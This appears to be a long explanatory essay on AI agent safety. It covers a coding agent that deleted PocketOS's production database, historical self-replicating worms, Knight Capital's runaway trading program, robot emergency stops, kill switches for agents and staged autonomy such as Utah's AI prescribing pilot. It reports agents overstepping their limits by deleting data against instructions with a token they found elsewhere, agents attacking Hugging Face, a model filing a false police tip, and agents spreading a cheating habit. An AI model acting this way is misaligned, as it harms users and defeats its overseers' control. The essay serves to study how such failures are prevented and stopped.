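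The agent had instructions not to take destructive or irreversible actions without permission. When Crane asked for an explanation, it listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it should have asked first. An explanation produced after the event is weak evidence of why the agent acted as it did. But it suggests that the agent could recognise the rule and apply it correctly to the case, which makes it harder to blame the wording of the instructions.

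PocketOS's backups had gone or become invisible along with the volume, and Crane at first announced that three months of reservations were lost. But Railway kept separate copies at another site in case of fires and hardware failures. After Railway's chief executive stepped in, staff restored the database from these copies in about an hour, according to SecureWorld. Crane confirmed the recovery on 27 April, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the data as apparently complete. The recovery could not undo the disruption to the rental companies, which had spent a weekend without their records.

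### The same command with different results

Eleven days before PocketOS's database was deleted, a person used the same command and deleted live data by mistake. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), antjanlaban, another Railway customer, describes deleting the wrong volume while trying to fix a conflict between two. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. Railway gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion made in its dashboard, but deletions made through its programming interface, which scripts and agents use, took effect at once.

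The thread does not show whether Railway's separate copies could have saved that customer's data too. If they could, "permanent" meant only that the customer could not undo the deletion. A company that runs a service may therefore be able to undo an action that its users cannot, and the users then depend on the company deciding to help.

After the PocketOS deletion, Railway changed the interface so that it also waits 48 hours before deleting anything. Abdelwahab explains the change on the company's behalf in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, and adds that Railway now delays the deletion of backups too. An agent running the same model and sending the same command a week later would have caused an interruption that its owner could end with an undo button.

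Abdelwahab's claim that the same problem can't happen again may be true of that command, but there are other ways to destroy a database. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad describes losing the bookings and financial records of a children's education business to a command given inside the database. The volume was intact, so Railway's delay did not apply. The customer had not set up backups and asked for the same rescue as PocketOS, but was told that Railway could not reverse individual database commands. The customer had saved a copy of the damaged files and was trying to rebuild the data from the database's log.

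Permissions matter as much as backups. Railway's tokens can give access to a whole account, to one workspace, or to a single project and even one environment within it. The token the agent found covered the whole account. Abdelwahab admits that Railway's process made it unclear which kind to choose and that the easiest choice gave more access than the work required. If the token had been limited to the practice copy, the same wrong guess could have led only to an error message.

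Factories use physical versions of the same precautions. A cage keeps people out of a robot's reach, and a lockout procedure cuts its power and prevents anyone from switching it back on during repairs. Layne recommends both for conventional industrial robots. In 1984, investigators examined the death of a worker who had entered a robot's cell without shutting off the power and was struck by the arm. A backup can still restore a database after every other precaution has failed, but with a heavy robot, nearly all the protection has to work before contact.

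### The missing television season

In October 2026, a Swedish television company appeared to have lost data, as PocketOS had, but without recovering it. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* repeated a report by the newspaper Aftonbladet, whose unnamed sources said that an AI agent with access to a production server had deleted the finished second season of *The Challenge Sverige*. The season was due to start on 22 November, according to *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* (Gil, 2026).

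TV4, the broadcaster, denied that an agent was responsible. Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reports that TV4 attributed the loss to human error after an investigation, with no AI involved, and that a backup had also failed. TV4 was better placed to know the facts than anonymous sources, although it has not published its evidence. It would be wrong to use the case as an example of what unsupervised agents do.

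The case is still a good example of partial recovery. The raw footage survived, so editors could cut the season again, and TV4 moved the premiere to 2027. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season of a Swedish reality show?* (2026) cites Aftonbladet's estimate that hundreds of days of work were lost. The new edit will differ from the old one, but viewers will probably not notice. The editors mostly lost time, and a working backup would have prevented that whether a person or a program had deleted the files.

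### Six actions and what it takes to undo them

Backups can restore lost information, but they can't undo its disclosure to the wrong person. Undoing a payment or trade usually requires the other party's agreement. Physical actions also vary in how easily they can be undone. A robot that puts a pan in the wrong cupboard, for example, can take it out again.

| Action | Can it be undone? | By whom | At what cost |
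|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting a company's live database | Yes, if a recent copy exists where the agent can't reach it | The hosting company | About an hour of restoration for PocketOS, after a 30-hour outage |
| Deleting a finished television edit whose backup has failed | Partly, if the raw footage survives | Editors, by doing the work again | Hundreds of days of work and a delayed premiere |
| Emailing a confidential memo to the wrong person | No, although the recipient may agree to delete it | Nobody | Anything from embarrassment to a lost job or contract |
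| Putting a pan in the wrong cupboard | Yes | The robot or anyone in the kitchen | A few seconds |
| Running a centrifuge until it breaks | No, but the owner can replace the machine | The plant's operators and suppliers | A new centrifuge and lost production |
| Injuring a worker so badly that they can never work again | No, although treatment may help | Nobody | An average of about $678,000 per claim in Ohio, besides what the worker has lost |

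The only permanent losses in the table that a replacement can't make good are a disclosure by a software agent and an injury caused by a robot. The injury is usually far worse, but a disclosure could also lead to an injury if a leaked address helped a violent person find somebody's home.

An engineer can ask these questions before giving an agent access to anything. If undoing a mistake would depend on a third party's goodwill, the agent should treat the action as irreversible, even if that party has helped somebody before. PocketOS's owner did not know that Railway's separate copies could save the company until Railway used them. The questions can also help the engineer decide where to add a delay. Holding a deletion or an email for an hour usually does little harm, but delaying a car's braking makes it more dangerous.

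### Where the law draws the line

Lawyers have used physical harm to distinguish robots from other software. In the best-known version of this argument, *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (2015), the American law professor Ryan Calo argued that robots combine data, which are easily spread and put to new uses, with the capacity to injure people physically. Earlier internet law dealt mostly with intangible harms, such as lost money, damaged reputations and breaches of privacy. Courts could be lenient with software makers because few cases involved physical injury.

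American law treats financial loss differently from physical injury. People who lose only money often cannot recover it from the maker of a defective product, except under a contract, and software contracts usually exclude most liability. Companies have a much harder time escaping liability when their products injure someone. Calo expected robots to disrupt this arrangement, and in an earlier article he proposed limited immunity for makers of robots that owners can reprogram, so that fear of lawsuits would not stop companies from building them.

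Calo was right that a robot is more likely than an ordinary program to injure someone who then sues, though software had physically harmed people long before he wrote. In the 1980s, faulty software in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses, and some of them died. His distinction is clearest for a machine sold with its own motors and less useful for an agent that starts as software only and later gains access to a power grid, a robot arm or a hired worker, because the maker may not know what the agent will end up using to act in the physical world.

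The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024, makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products even if nobody was careless. It treats software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's own device or is available over a network, so the same rules apply to a defective coding agent and a defective robot. The directive does not cover free and open-source software unless someone supplies it as part of a business.

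Under the directive, damage also includes the destruction or corruption of data, alongside death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm and damage to property. If a defective agent erased a family's photographs, the family could claim the cost of restoring them. How much the maker owes depends partly on whether the loss can be undone, because the directive's preamble says there may be no material loss if the owner can get the data back without paying, for example from a backup.

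PocketOS could not have claimed under the directive, because only individuals can claim and the data must not be for professional use. The directive also treats leaks differently from destruction, since a purely financial loss or a breach of privacy does not by itself create liability. The confidential memo in the table would therefore fall outside it, although data protection law might apply. A person who is physically injured, by contrast, can claim whether the accident happened at home or at work.

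As of 5 December 2026, member states have four days left to put the new directive into national law. It covers products that go on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. Products already on sale remain under the 1985 directive, which does not mention software or list lost data as damage. If one company's agent destroys another's records, the two companies will still have to settle the loss mainly through their contracts, so a business that lets an agent work unsupervised should check what its suppliers have promised to restore.

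## Whether a released agent can be found and stopped

Contracts and backups limit the damage from a mistake, but somebody still has to stop the agent before it makes another. Franklin and Graesser observed in 1996 that a software agent typically runs until it decides not to. They wrote that a person can pull the plug, "but not always", because mobile agents on the Internet "may be beyond calling back". Mobile agents are programs that can move themselves to other machines, as the softbot builders hoped theirs would.

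Robots are in most ways easier to stop than programs, because a robot is in one place and anyone who can reach its power supply can turn it off. A program may be running on computers whose owners don't know it is there. It can also start copies of itself and take thousands of actions before anyone looks. How hard a program is to stop depends a great deal on what its owner prepared before releasing it.

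### How a robot stops

A robot's emergency stop is usually a red button on a yellow background. Pressing it overrides whatever the robot is doing. In some designs, the button immediately cuts power to the motors and the brakes engage. In others, the motors slow the arm in a controlled way before losing power. The button stays down until somebody resets it by hand, and resetting it must not set the robot moving again.

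The latest ISO safety standard for industrial robot installations (ISO, 2025) covers emergency stops, protective stops and normal stops separately. A safety device triggers a protective stop, for example when someone opens a gate, while operators use normal stops in everyday work. The standard also has a clause on the emergency stop's span of control, meaning which machines a button stops. In a cell with several robots, someone who presses the nearest button needs to know whether it will stop all of them.

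An emergency stop helps only if a person is there to press it. The robot that killed a worker in 1979 kept running for half an hour because nobody knew what had happened. A robot that works unsupervised near people therefore has to detect them and stop by itself.

One way to do this is speed and separation monitoring, which NIST, the American standards institute, describes as preventing contact by limiting the robot's speed and keeping it far enough from the person. The rules for calculating "far enough" come from ISO/TS 15066, a specification for robots that work alongside people. According to The Robot Report, the revised ISO standard has now absorbed it. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring*, give the formula for the protective separation distance:

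$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

Here $S_h$ is how far the person moves while the robot reacts and stops, $S_r$ is how far the robot moves while it reacts, and $S_s$ is how far it moves while braking. $C$ is how far a hand or arm can reach into the monitored area before the sensor registers it. $Z_d$ and $Z_r$ allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. Designers who don't measure the person's speed can assume 1.6 metres per second, a brisk walk. Then $S_h = 1.6\,(T_r + T_s)$, where $T_r$ is the robot's reaction time and $T_s$ is its stopping time.

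Suppose a robot arm is moving towards a person at 1 metre per second, takes 0.1 seconds to react and then brakes steadily to a halt in 0.3 seconds.

| Part of the distance | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| Person walking during reaction and braking | 1.6 × 0.4 | 0.64 |
| Robot moving before it brakes | 1 × 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Robot moving while it brakes | ½ × 1 × 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Margin for reach and measurement errors | assumed | 0.20 |
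| Total | | 1.09 |

The robot has to begin stopping when the person is 1.09 metres away, and more than half of that distance comes from the person's walking. Every extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 0.26 metres. If the arm moves at half the speed and brakes just as hard, it needs only 0.69 metres, so a robot that slows down first can let people come closer.

Automation World's *Collaborative Robot Safety* explains that the method assumes a robot is dangerous when moving and safe when stationary. This assumption is good for an arm bolted to the floor but poor for a humanoid that needs power to stay upright, or for a driverless car that stops in a motorway lane.

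Most of these sensors can't distinguish a person from a driverless cart, so the robot slows down for both. Himmelsbach and colleagues consider this wasteful and propose using thermal cameras, which detected people up to four metres away in their tests, so that the robot can keep working when only a cart is near. The existing systems at least err on the side of safety. Engineers can't easily use this approach for software, because an agent on a live network is always in contact with something, and a monitor that halted it at every contact would prevent it from working at all.

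### Stopping distance in actions

The same reasoning gives a stopping distance for software, in actions instead of metres. If an agent takes $r$ actions a second, somebody needs $T_n$ seconds to notice a problem and $T_h$ seconds to halt the agent, then the number of actions it takes in the meantime is

$$N = r\,(T_n + T_h).$$

If an agent takes 20 actions a second and its owner needs ten minutes to notice and halt it, the agent will have taken 12,000 actions. A large model makes decisions much more slowly, but it can write a program that deletes files or sends messages at least 20 times a second.

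Nearly all of the time needed to stop an agent is usually spent noticing the problem, since the halt may take only one command. The robot in the example notices faster because its sensor checks for people many times a second. An owner can shorten the delay with an automatic limit. If the harness pauses the agent after 100 risky actions, the agent stops within five seconds even if everyone is asleep. But a single action can do the damage, and no person would have reacted in the nine seconds it took to delete PocketOS's database.

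Delay matters far more when an agent can copy itself. Suppose the agent and each of its copies start one new copy a minute. After ten minutes there are 1,024 agents, which have taken about 1.2 million actions in total. An owner who then halts the original still has to find the other 1,023.

### The Xerox worms

At Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, more than a hundred computers, called Altos, shared a network, and many were idle at night. *The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) describes programs that spread across the idle machines to use their spare processing power. Shoch and Hupp took the name from John Brunner's novel *The Shockwave Rider*, in which a "tapeworm" spreads through a computer network and nobody can kill it.

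Each worm consisted of segments, one per computer, that kept sending each other their status. If a segment stopped reporting, the others selected one segment to replace it. That segment queried computers one at a time until it found an idle one, which then loaded the program. As a precaution, Shoch and Hupp designed the worm so that it could not take over a computer that was running something else. They also gave it no code for using a local disk, so it could not damage files on a disk left in the drive.

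Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running overnight on a few machines as a test, and in the morning they found dozens of computers dead. When they restarted one, it ran normally for a moment before the worm loaded itself and the computer crashed again. They suspected that a copy of the program had become corrupted, so that every new segment crashed as it started. The surviving segments then detected the loss and searched for another machine. Nobody knew which computers still had working segments, and some of the machines were behind locked doors.

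The researchers could stop the worm because they had prepared for this, out of what they call "an ill-formed but very real concern". A separate control program sent a special packet that stopped every worm, whatever it was doing. This left 100 crashed Altos around the building. They could not be restarted over the network, so somebody had to walk to each one.

They were also somewhat lucky. If their guess was right, the corruption was in the part of the program that started new segments. If it had been in the part that listened for the stop packet, they would have had to chase the worm from room to room. A stop command that the program itself must carry out may fail because of the same malfunction that makes it necessary.

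Worms could also grow too large without any corruption. Shoch and Hupp describe a worm with two segments at opposite ends of a cable. If somebody disconnects the cable in the middle, each segment treats the other as failed and finds a replacement. When the cable is reconnected, there are two worms, although every segment has followed its rules.

Their answer was a "worm watcher", a separate program that monitored the whole network. It could shrink or shut down a worm that grew past a set limit, and it kept a log that helped them work out what had gone wrong. After the test period the worms ran without trouble until somebody stopped them on purpose, and one ran for more than a month. So a program that copies itself can be kept under control, at least where one organisation owns all the computers and something outside the program counts the copies.

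Another approach is to send a second program to find and stop the first. In the early 1970s, a program called Creeper moved around the Arpanet, the network that preceded the Internet, and one version sometimes copied itself. Another program, Reaper, travelled the same network looking for copies of Creeper and logging them out. A program like Reaper can search machines the owner can't visit, but the owner then has two mobile programs to keep track of.

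### The Morris worm and its one-in-seven rule

Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, apparently built no stop signal into the worm he released on 2 November 1988. He wanted to demonstrate weaknesses in network security. The federal appeals court for the Second Circuit, which upheld his conviction in *United States v. Morris* (1991), wrote that he meant the worm to spread widely without drawing attention and made it hard to read so that other programmers could not easily kill it.

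Too many copies on one computer would have slowed it down and revealed the worm. The worm therefore checked whether each computer already had a copy, and normally did not add another if the computer reported one. Morris worried that programmers would protect their computers by making them falsely report a copy, so he had the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time it got that response.

In *A Tour of the Worm*, Seeley reconstructs how this worked from the program itself. When a new copy arrived on a computer that already had one, the two used random numbers to decide which would shut down. One new copy in seven skipped this step and became what Seeley calls "immortal". On average, then, every seven arrivals added one permanent copy, so a computer would have about ten extra copies after 70 arrivals. After only five arrivals, the chance of at least one extra copy was $1 - (6/7)^5$, or about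 54 per cent.

Every extra copy also searched for computers to visit, so the number of arrivals grew with the number of copies. The rule looks cautious only if arrivals are few and fixed in number. Suppose each copy makes seven visits a day to computers that already have the worm. It then adds one permanent copy a day, so the total doubles daily and is 128 times as large after a week. Morris had expected people to shut each computer down every week or two, which would clear out the copies, but that would have been enough only if visits were rare.

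They were very frequent. The real program also had faults that this calculation leaves out. A copy that lost the draw could do a lot of work before it shut down, and new copies had no record of which computers their parent copies had visited, so they kept going back to the same ones.

Seeley's chronology describes the fight against the worm on one machine, the main computer of the University of Utah's computer science department. The worm arrived at 8.49 in the evening, Pacific time. By 10.06 the computer was running as many processes as it could and was unusable. Jeff Forys, who worked there, killed all the copies at 10.20. Twenty-one minutes later, new arrivals had raised the average number of jobs waiting to run to 27, compared with the usual 0.5 to 2 for that time of evening. Forys shut the computer down. After it restarted, the average reached 37, although he kept killing copies.

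Morris soon saw that the worm was spreading much faster than he had planned and contacted a friend at Harvard. They sent an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm. The court says the message got through too late because the network was clogged. Seeley says it took almost two days to arrive because it had to pass through a gateway that people had shut down to fight the worm. Disconnecting a machine is often the right response to a runaway program, but it also cuts off instructions and repairs. Anyone who plans to stop an agent over a network should have another way to reach the people involved, such as a list of phone numbers.

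*Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, puts the number of infected computers at up to 6,000, out of more than 60,000 on the Internet. Most sites had removed the worm after two days. The Internet then consisted of over 500 self-managed networks, with nobody in charge of the whole. GAO found that this made it harder to warn sites, coordinate the response and distribute repairs. The Second Circuit cites estimates that dealing with the worm cost each site between $200 and more than $53,000.

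Nobody recalled the Morris worm, so the people who ran each site had to remove it from their own computers after university experts analyzed the program. They could take two days to do this with little lasting harm only because the worm did not destroy files. GAO thought a few changes to the program could have caused widespread damage.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital took about 45 minutes to stop a faulty trading program, even though it was running on the company's own servers while staff were at work. The SEC, the American stock market regulator, explains why in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

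The program split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. It still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked without it.

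In July 2012 a technician installed new code on seven of the program's servers but missed the eighth. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg. When the market opened on 1 August, the seven updated servers handled orders correctly. On the eighth, the setting activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it received no signal that it had traded enough. It produced more than 4 million trades from 212 customer orders, or about 1,500 a second.

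Another part of Knight's system had registered that the orders were complete, but this information never reached the program sending them. By Franklin and Graesser's definition, that program was hardly an agent, since it got no useful feedback from its own actions. A better program might have stopped by itself. But this one was as hard for people to deal with as a runaway agent would have been, because it acted far faster than they could find out what was wrong.

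From about 8.01 that morning, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails that named the program and an error, "Power Peg disabled". The emails were not designed as alerts, staff did not usually read them, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9.30. After that, senior staff could see a large position building up in one of the firm's accounts. The account mixed trades from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the position came from, and the monitoring tool fell behind when trading was heavy.

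The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. By the end, the firm had about $3.5 billion of stocks it had not meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of others that it would have to buy back. If those positions grew at a steady rate, they passed the limit in less than a second. An automatic block at that point might have delayed some customers. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups, so it knew how to build them.

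Knight's engineers tried to repair the program while it was still trading, and one attempt made things worse. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and those servers began running Power Peg too. Knight had no procedure for halting the program when it malfunctioned, and the SEC concluded that the staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect it. Factory workers don't have to diagnose a robot's fault before they press the emergency stop, and the same rule would have served Knight much better than an attempted repair.

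Stopping the program also did not prevent Knight's $460 million loss, which came from the unwanted positions the company still held. A halted program may leave behind debts, locked accounts or, as at Xerox, a hundred crashed computers, whereas a robot arm is usually harmless once it stops moving.

### Finding out late

Developers in 2026 have also had trouble noticing what their agents do. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that in July about 1,200 OpenAI agents were in contact with one another, and about 700 of them attacked the AI company Hugging Face over six days. OpenAI did not know about the breach until a week after it happened, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

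A much smaller case took longer to become public. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. In July one of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

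An emergency stop would not have helped here, because the agent had finished its one harmful action long before anyone looked. Prompt detection would have helped, because Anthropic could have told the police to ignore the tip. If a detective had taken the tip seriously, two months would have been long enough to waste a lot of work or put an innocent person under suspicion. For this kind of harm, how soon the people affected find out matters more than how soon the agent stops.

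Agents built on foundation models can also spread a behaviour without copying themselves. In Vaid's experiments, for example, cheating spread between teammates. An engineer who halts the first agent to cheat may be too late to contain the behaviour if its teammates have already read how it was done.

The Xerox packet could stop every worm because every worm ran the same program. An engineer can also halt a whole group of agents, but has no similar signal that makes them drop one habit and keep working. Clearing their shared record is not enough, because in Vaid's tests the habit usually remained afterward. The engineer would presumably have to find out which agents had seen the cheat and restart them without their histories. The tests don't show how often this problem occurs in ordinary work.

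### What an owner can switch off

In some respects, today's agents should be easier to find and stop than the old worms. The harness can record every command an agent issues and every result it gets, a far better record than investigators have after most accidents with machines. An agent also needs computers to run on and credentials for the services it uses, and their owners can withdraw both.

The size of large models also makes a released agent easier to stop. The Morris worm could run on thousands of ordinary university machines. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte of memory, which would fill about thirteen graphics processors with 80 gigabytes each. An agent that uses such a model can't move it to an office computer. The agent can copy its harness, which is small, but every copy still has to send its prompts to the same model. The company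 that runs the model can refuse all those prompts at once. This works better than the Xerox packet because the copies don't have to obey a command.

Each of these switches leaves something running, though.

| What the owner withdraws | What stops | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | New decisions by the agent and its copies | Programs the agent has already started or scheduled |
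| Credentials | New actions on the services that check them | Sessions that are already open, and anything the agent does with other credentials |
| The computer it runs on | Everything on that computer | Copies and programs on other computers |
| The network connection | New effects on the outside world | Changes on the same computer, and orders or messages already sent |

An agent is easiest to control when one company runs the model, gives the agent few credentials and keeps it on company-owned computers. Xerox's worms were in roughly this position once they had a watcher. An owner in this position can be fairly sure of stopping the agent by withdrawing everything in the table at once, but may still have to repair what it did.

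An agent is harder to stop when it can get credentials its owner doesn't know about. PocketOS's agent found its access token in an unrelated file, so cancelling the credentials it had been given would not have been enough. An agent is also harder to stop on other people's computers, where its owner may have no right to switch anything off and may not know whom to call. A record of who is responsible for each agent would help there.

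No company can cut off access to small models that anyone can download, some of which run on an ordinary laptop. If an agent built on one of these spread to strangers' computers, it would be about as hard to call back as the Morris worm, and Franklin and Graesser's remark would apply in full.

People usually put too much confidence in logs. Knight's 97 emails were a kind of log, and they were accurate and on time, but nobody acted on them in time. Some of the Morris worm's earliest files were found on an MIT computer whose system log had been broken for two weeks, so nobody could establish exactly when the files had appeared. A log helps to stop an agent only if it is working, the agent can't alter it, and a person or program with the authority to act reads it soon enough.

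Companies that install robots measure how long each one takes to stop, because that determines how far it must be kept from people. The owner of a software agent could run a similar test before release by having a harmless test agent break an agreed rule at a time the staff don't expect, then recording how long they take to notice and to halt every copy. Multiplying the sum of those two times by the agent's normal number of actions per second gives the number of actions the owner should expect to have to undo.

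## How far agents should be left unsupervised

An owner who knows how long an agent takes to stop must still decide how closely to watch it, and researchers disagree about this. Some think nobody should build agents that act without any human control. Others would relax supervision in stages as an agent proves reliable, or use rules and records for part of a supervisor's work. Others expect organisations to keep control of agents with much the same methods they use for staff and machines. Each position depends on assumptions about how well people supervise agents, and there is now some evidence on this.

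### The case against full autonomy

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) ranks agents by how much control the model has over the program. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At successively higher levels, the output determines which of two paths the program takes, which tool the program runs and with what inputs, and whether the program continues. At the highest level, the model writes and runs new code.

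Mitchell and colleagues argue that the risk to people grows with each step toward autonomy because errors have more room to compound. A chatbot that gets a fact wrong gives a false answer, but an agent may choose the wrong tool because of the error and then build further steps on the result. A stranger could also hijack an agent with instructions to leak confidential information, then use that information to find more victims. An agent that can write and run any code might override the controls people have placed on it. They therefore prefer semi-autonomous agents, which keep some human control.

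They reached these conclusions by collecting what companies, researchers and journalists had written about agents and sorting the benefits and risks by the values involved. They did not measure harm. Their claim is plausible for one agent doing one task, but it doesn't follow that an agent is more dangerous than the person it replaces. Waymo's cars, for example, have no human driver and have serious crashes far less often than people do.

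They also leave unclear what they want to prohibit. Their text defines a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and execute its own code "beyond predefined constraints", but their scale leaves out the constraints. By the scale alone, Codex is fully autonomous whenever it writes and runs a program. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such scales, reports that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) reserves the term for AI that can develop its own objectives. The definition that mentions constraints seems the most useful, because an engineer can check whether an agent can change its own limits.

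Microsoft has proposed rules for how models behave rather than limits on what people build. It published a draft code of conduct for its in-house models in September 2026, as Gibson (2026) reports in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*. The 37-page draft is meant to guide development from 2027, according to Revell (2026) in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. It ranks human control above finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down and must fail a task rather than work around the rules.

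An agent that followed this code would have stopped when its credential didn't match, instead of finding another one and deleting PocketOS's database. The code allows an agent to work alone for days, provided it stops when blocked. But the code works only if the model obeys it, and in 2026 testers repeatedly found models breaking rules they had just acknowledged. Companies that compete on finished tasks will also be tempted to relax the rule, because an agent that stops at two in the morning leaves the job undone until somebody arrives.

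### Levels for agents and levels for cars

Engineers have graded automation since the 1970s, when Sheridan and Verplank devised a ten-level scale for controlling undersea machines from a distance. Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, propose five levels for software agents, each named after the user's role. Freeing space on a disk would look like this:

| Level | The user is | How the work is divided |
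|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user picks each file and tells the agent what to do with it |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan the clean-up, and the user can take over at any point |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads, and asks the user which projects are finished |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone but asks before deleting anything that has no backup |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything, while the user can read the log and press an off switch |

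Feng and colleagues separate autonomy from capability. They place Voyager, which could only play Minecraft, at autonomy level 5 because its users only watched. Designers can also choose to have a highly capable agent work at level 1.

Anyone who uses such labels in a contract should name the scale, because the same label can mean different things. On an earlier scale by Morris and colleagues, which *Defining AI Agents* also describes, the "consultant" at level 2 is an AI that contributes only when a person calls on it. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the consultant at level 3 is the user, and the agent is in charge.

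The best-known scale is for driving, which the engineering society SAE publishes as J3016. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road. At level 3, the driver may look away under certain conditions but must take over when the car signals. At level 4, the car drives itself within set limits, such as a mapped city, and at level 5 it can drive anywhere a person could. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) cites these levels as evidence that a scale can serve as a basis for regulation in a dangerous field.

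Like the driving scale, a scale for agents should specify the conditions under which each level applies and who must act when something goes wrong. The analogy is weak in other respects, because driving is a single task with familiar dangers, whereas an agent at level 4 might correct a spelling mistake and then move money. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) makes the related point that whether an action can be undone depends on the action and how hard it is to reverse, not on who authorised it. For example, a user's approval does not make a deletion any less permanent.

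Taking over from an agent can also be harder than taking the wheel of a self-driving car, where the driver can see the road. A user who interrupts an agent after 4,000 commands first has to find out what it has done. Users can also often move an agent from level 4 to level 5 by changing one setting, while a car's level depends on years of engineering.

The middle levels of automation are risky for both software agents and robots, because they rely on the attention of a person who has little to do. In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. The person whose job was to watch the road had been looking at a phone.

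### Utah's prescribing pilot

In October 2026 Utah began a trial that gradually removes supervision from an AI that prescribes acne treatment. Patients answer questions and scan their face from five angles in an app made by Nolla Health. The AI then produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription. The trial is one of the clearest examples of granting autonomy in stages, although the AI is barely an agent by Franklin and Graesser's definition, since it acts once and may have no further contact with the patient until a refill.

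For the first 100 patients, a doctor must approve every prescription before the patient gets it. For the next 400, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a doctor reviews every case afterwards. After that, doctors check only a sample.

Accounts differ on how often doctors review the AI's prescriptions. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes daily reviews in the second stage and a weekly sample in the third. Leib (2026), in *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'*, quotes the company as saying that second-stage reviews are "at least weekly" and that the third-stage sample is 10 per cent of prescriptions each month. The company says doctors will also review every case with a side effect. To move up a stage, the AI needs 95 per cent agreement with doctors, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

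A hundred cases are enough to identify a poor prescriber. If doctors agreed with only 90 per cent of the AI's prescriptions in the long run, it would have about a 6 per cent chance of reaching 95 agreements in the first 100. Rare harm is much harder to detect. If the AI seriously harmed one patient in 1,000, there would be about a 61 per cent chance ($0.999^{500}$) of seeing no such case among the first 500.

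The third stage uses an even smaller sample. Suppose the AI writes 1,000 prescriptions a month and five of them are wrong. The probability that a 10 per cent sample would include at least one of the five is $1 - 0.9^5 \approx 0.41$, so the doctors would see no error in most months. They would have to rely on patients to report problems.

These weaknesses matter less for acne than for most conditions. The AI can choose only from pre-approved topical treatments, and it can't treat severe cases. Patients can message a doctor at any time, and many who react badly to a cream can stop using it. A good record with acne would therefore be weak evidence for letting an AI prescribe heart medicine.

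An earlier trial in Utah has longer stages. It lets an AI made by Doctronic renew prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions. Doctors review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. In the first five months, the reviewing doctors agreed with 91 per cent of the AI's recommendations to renew, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. That rate would not meet Nolla's target. The doctors worked for Doctronic, and the state has begun an independent review. Nolla's trial should have one too, because Nolla's chief medical adviser is among the doctors overseeing it.

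The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output, even as doctors reduce their supervision. However, the state has waived only its own rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the trial leaves open whether federal law treats the AI as a medical device that needs approval.

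### Rules and records in place of a supervisor

A supervisor's jobs include telling an agent where not to go and knowing whom to call when it misbehaves. People began using written rules for some of these jobs in the early days of the web, when software agents called web robots followed links from page to page. Some requested pages so quickly that they overloaded web servers.

In 1993 the software engineer Martijn Koster published guidelines for people writing web robots. He asked them to consider whether the world needed another robot, to test it on their own machines first, to leave time between its requests, and to have it give its name and a contact address. He also told them not to start a robot and then go on holiday, because only they could fix it if it upset people. He expected someone to be available, though not to approve each request.

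A year later Koster and others on a mailing list agreed on the robots exclusion file, a short text file called `robots.txt` that a website's owner puts at a fixed address. The line `User-agent: *` applies to all robots, and `Disallow: /drafts/` is a request to stay out of the drafts folder. A well-behaved robot reads the file first and skips whatever it lists. Unlike the constraints that Weld and Etzioni gave their softbot, these prohibitions come from the people whose computers the agent visits.

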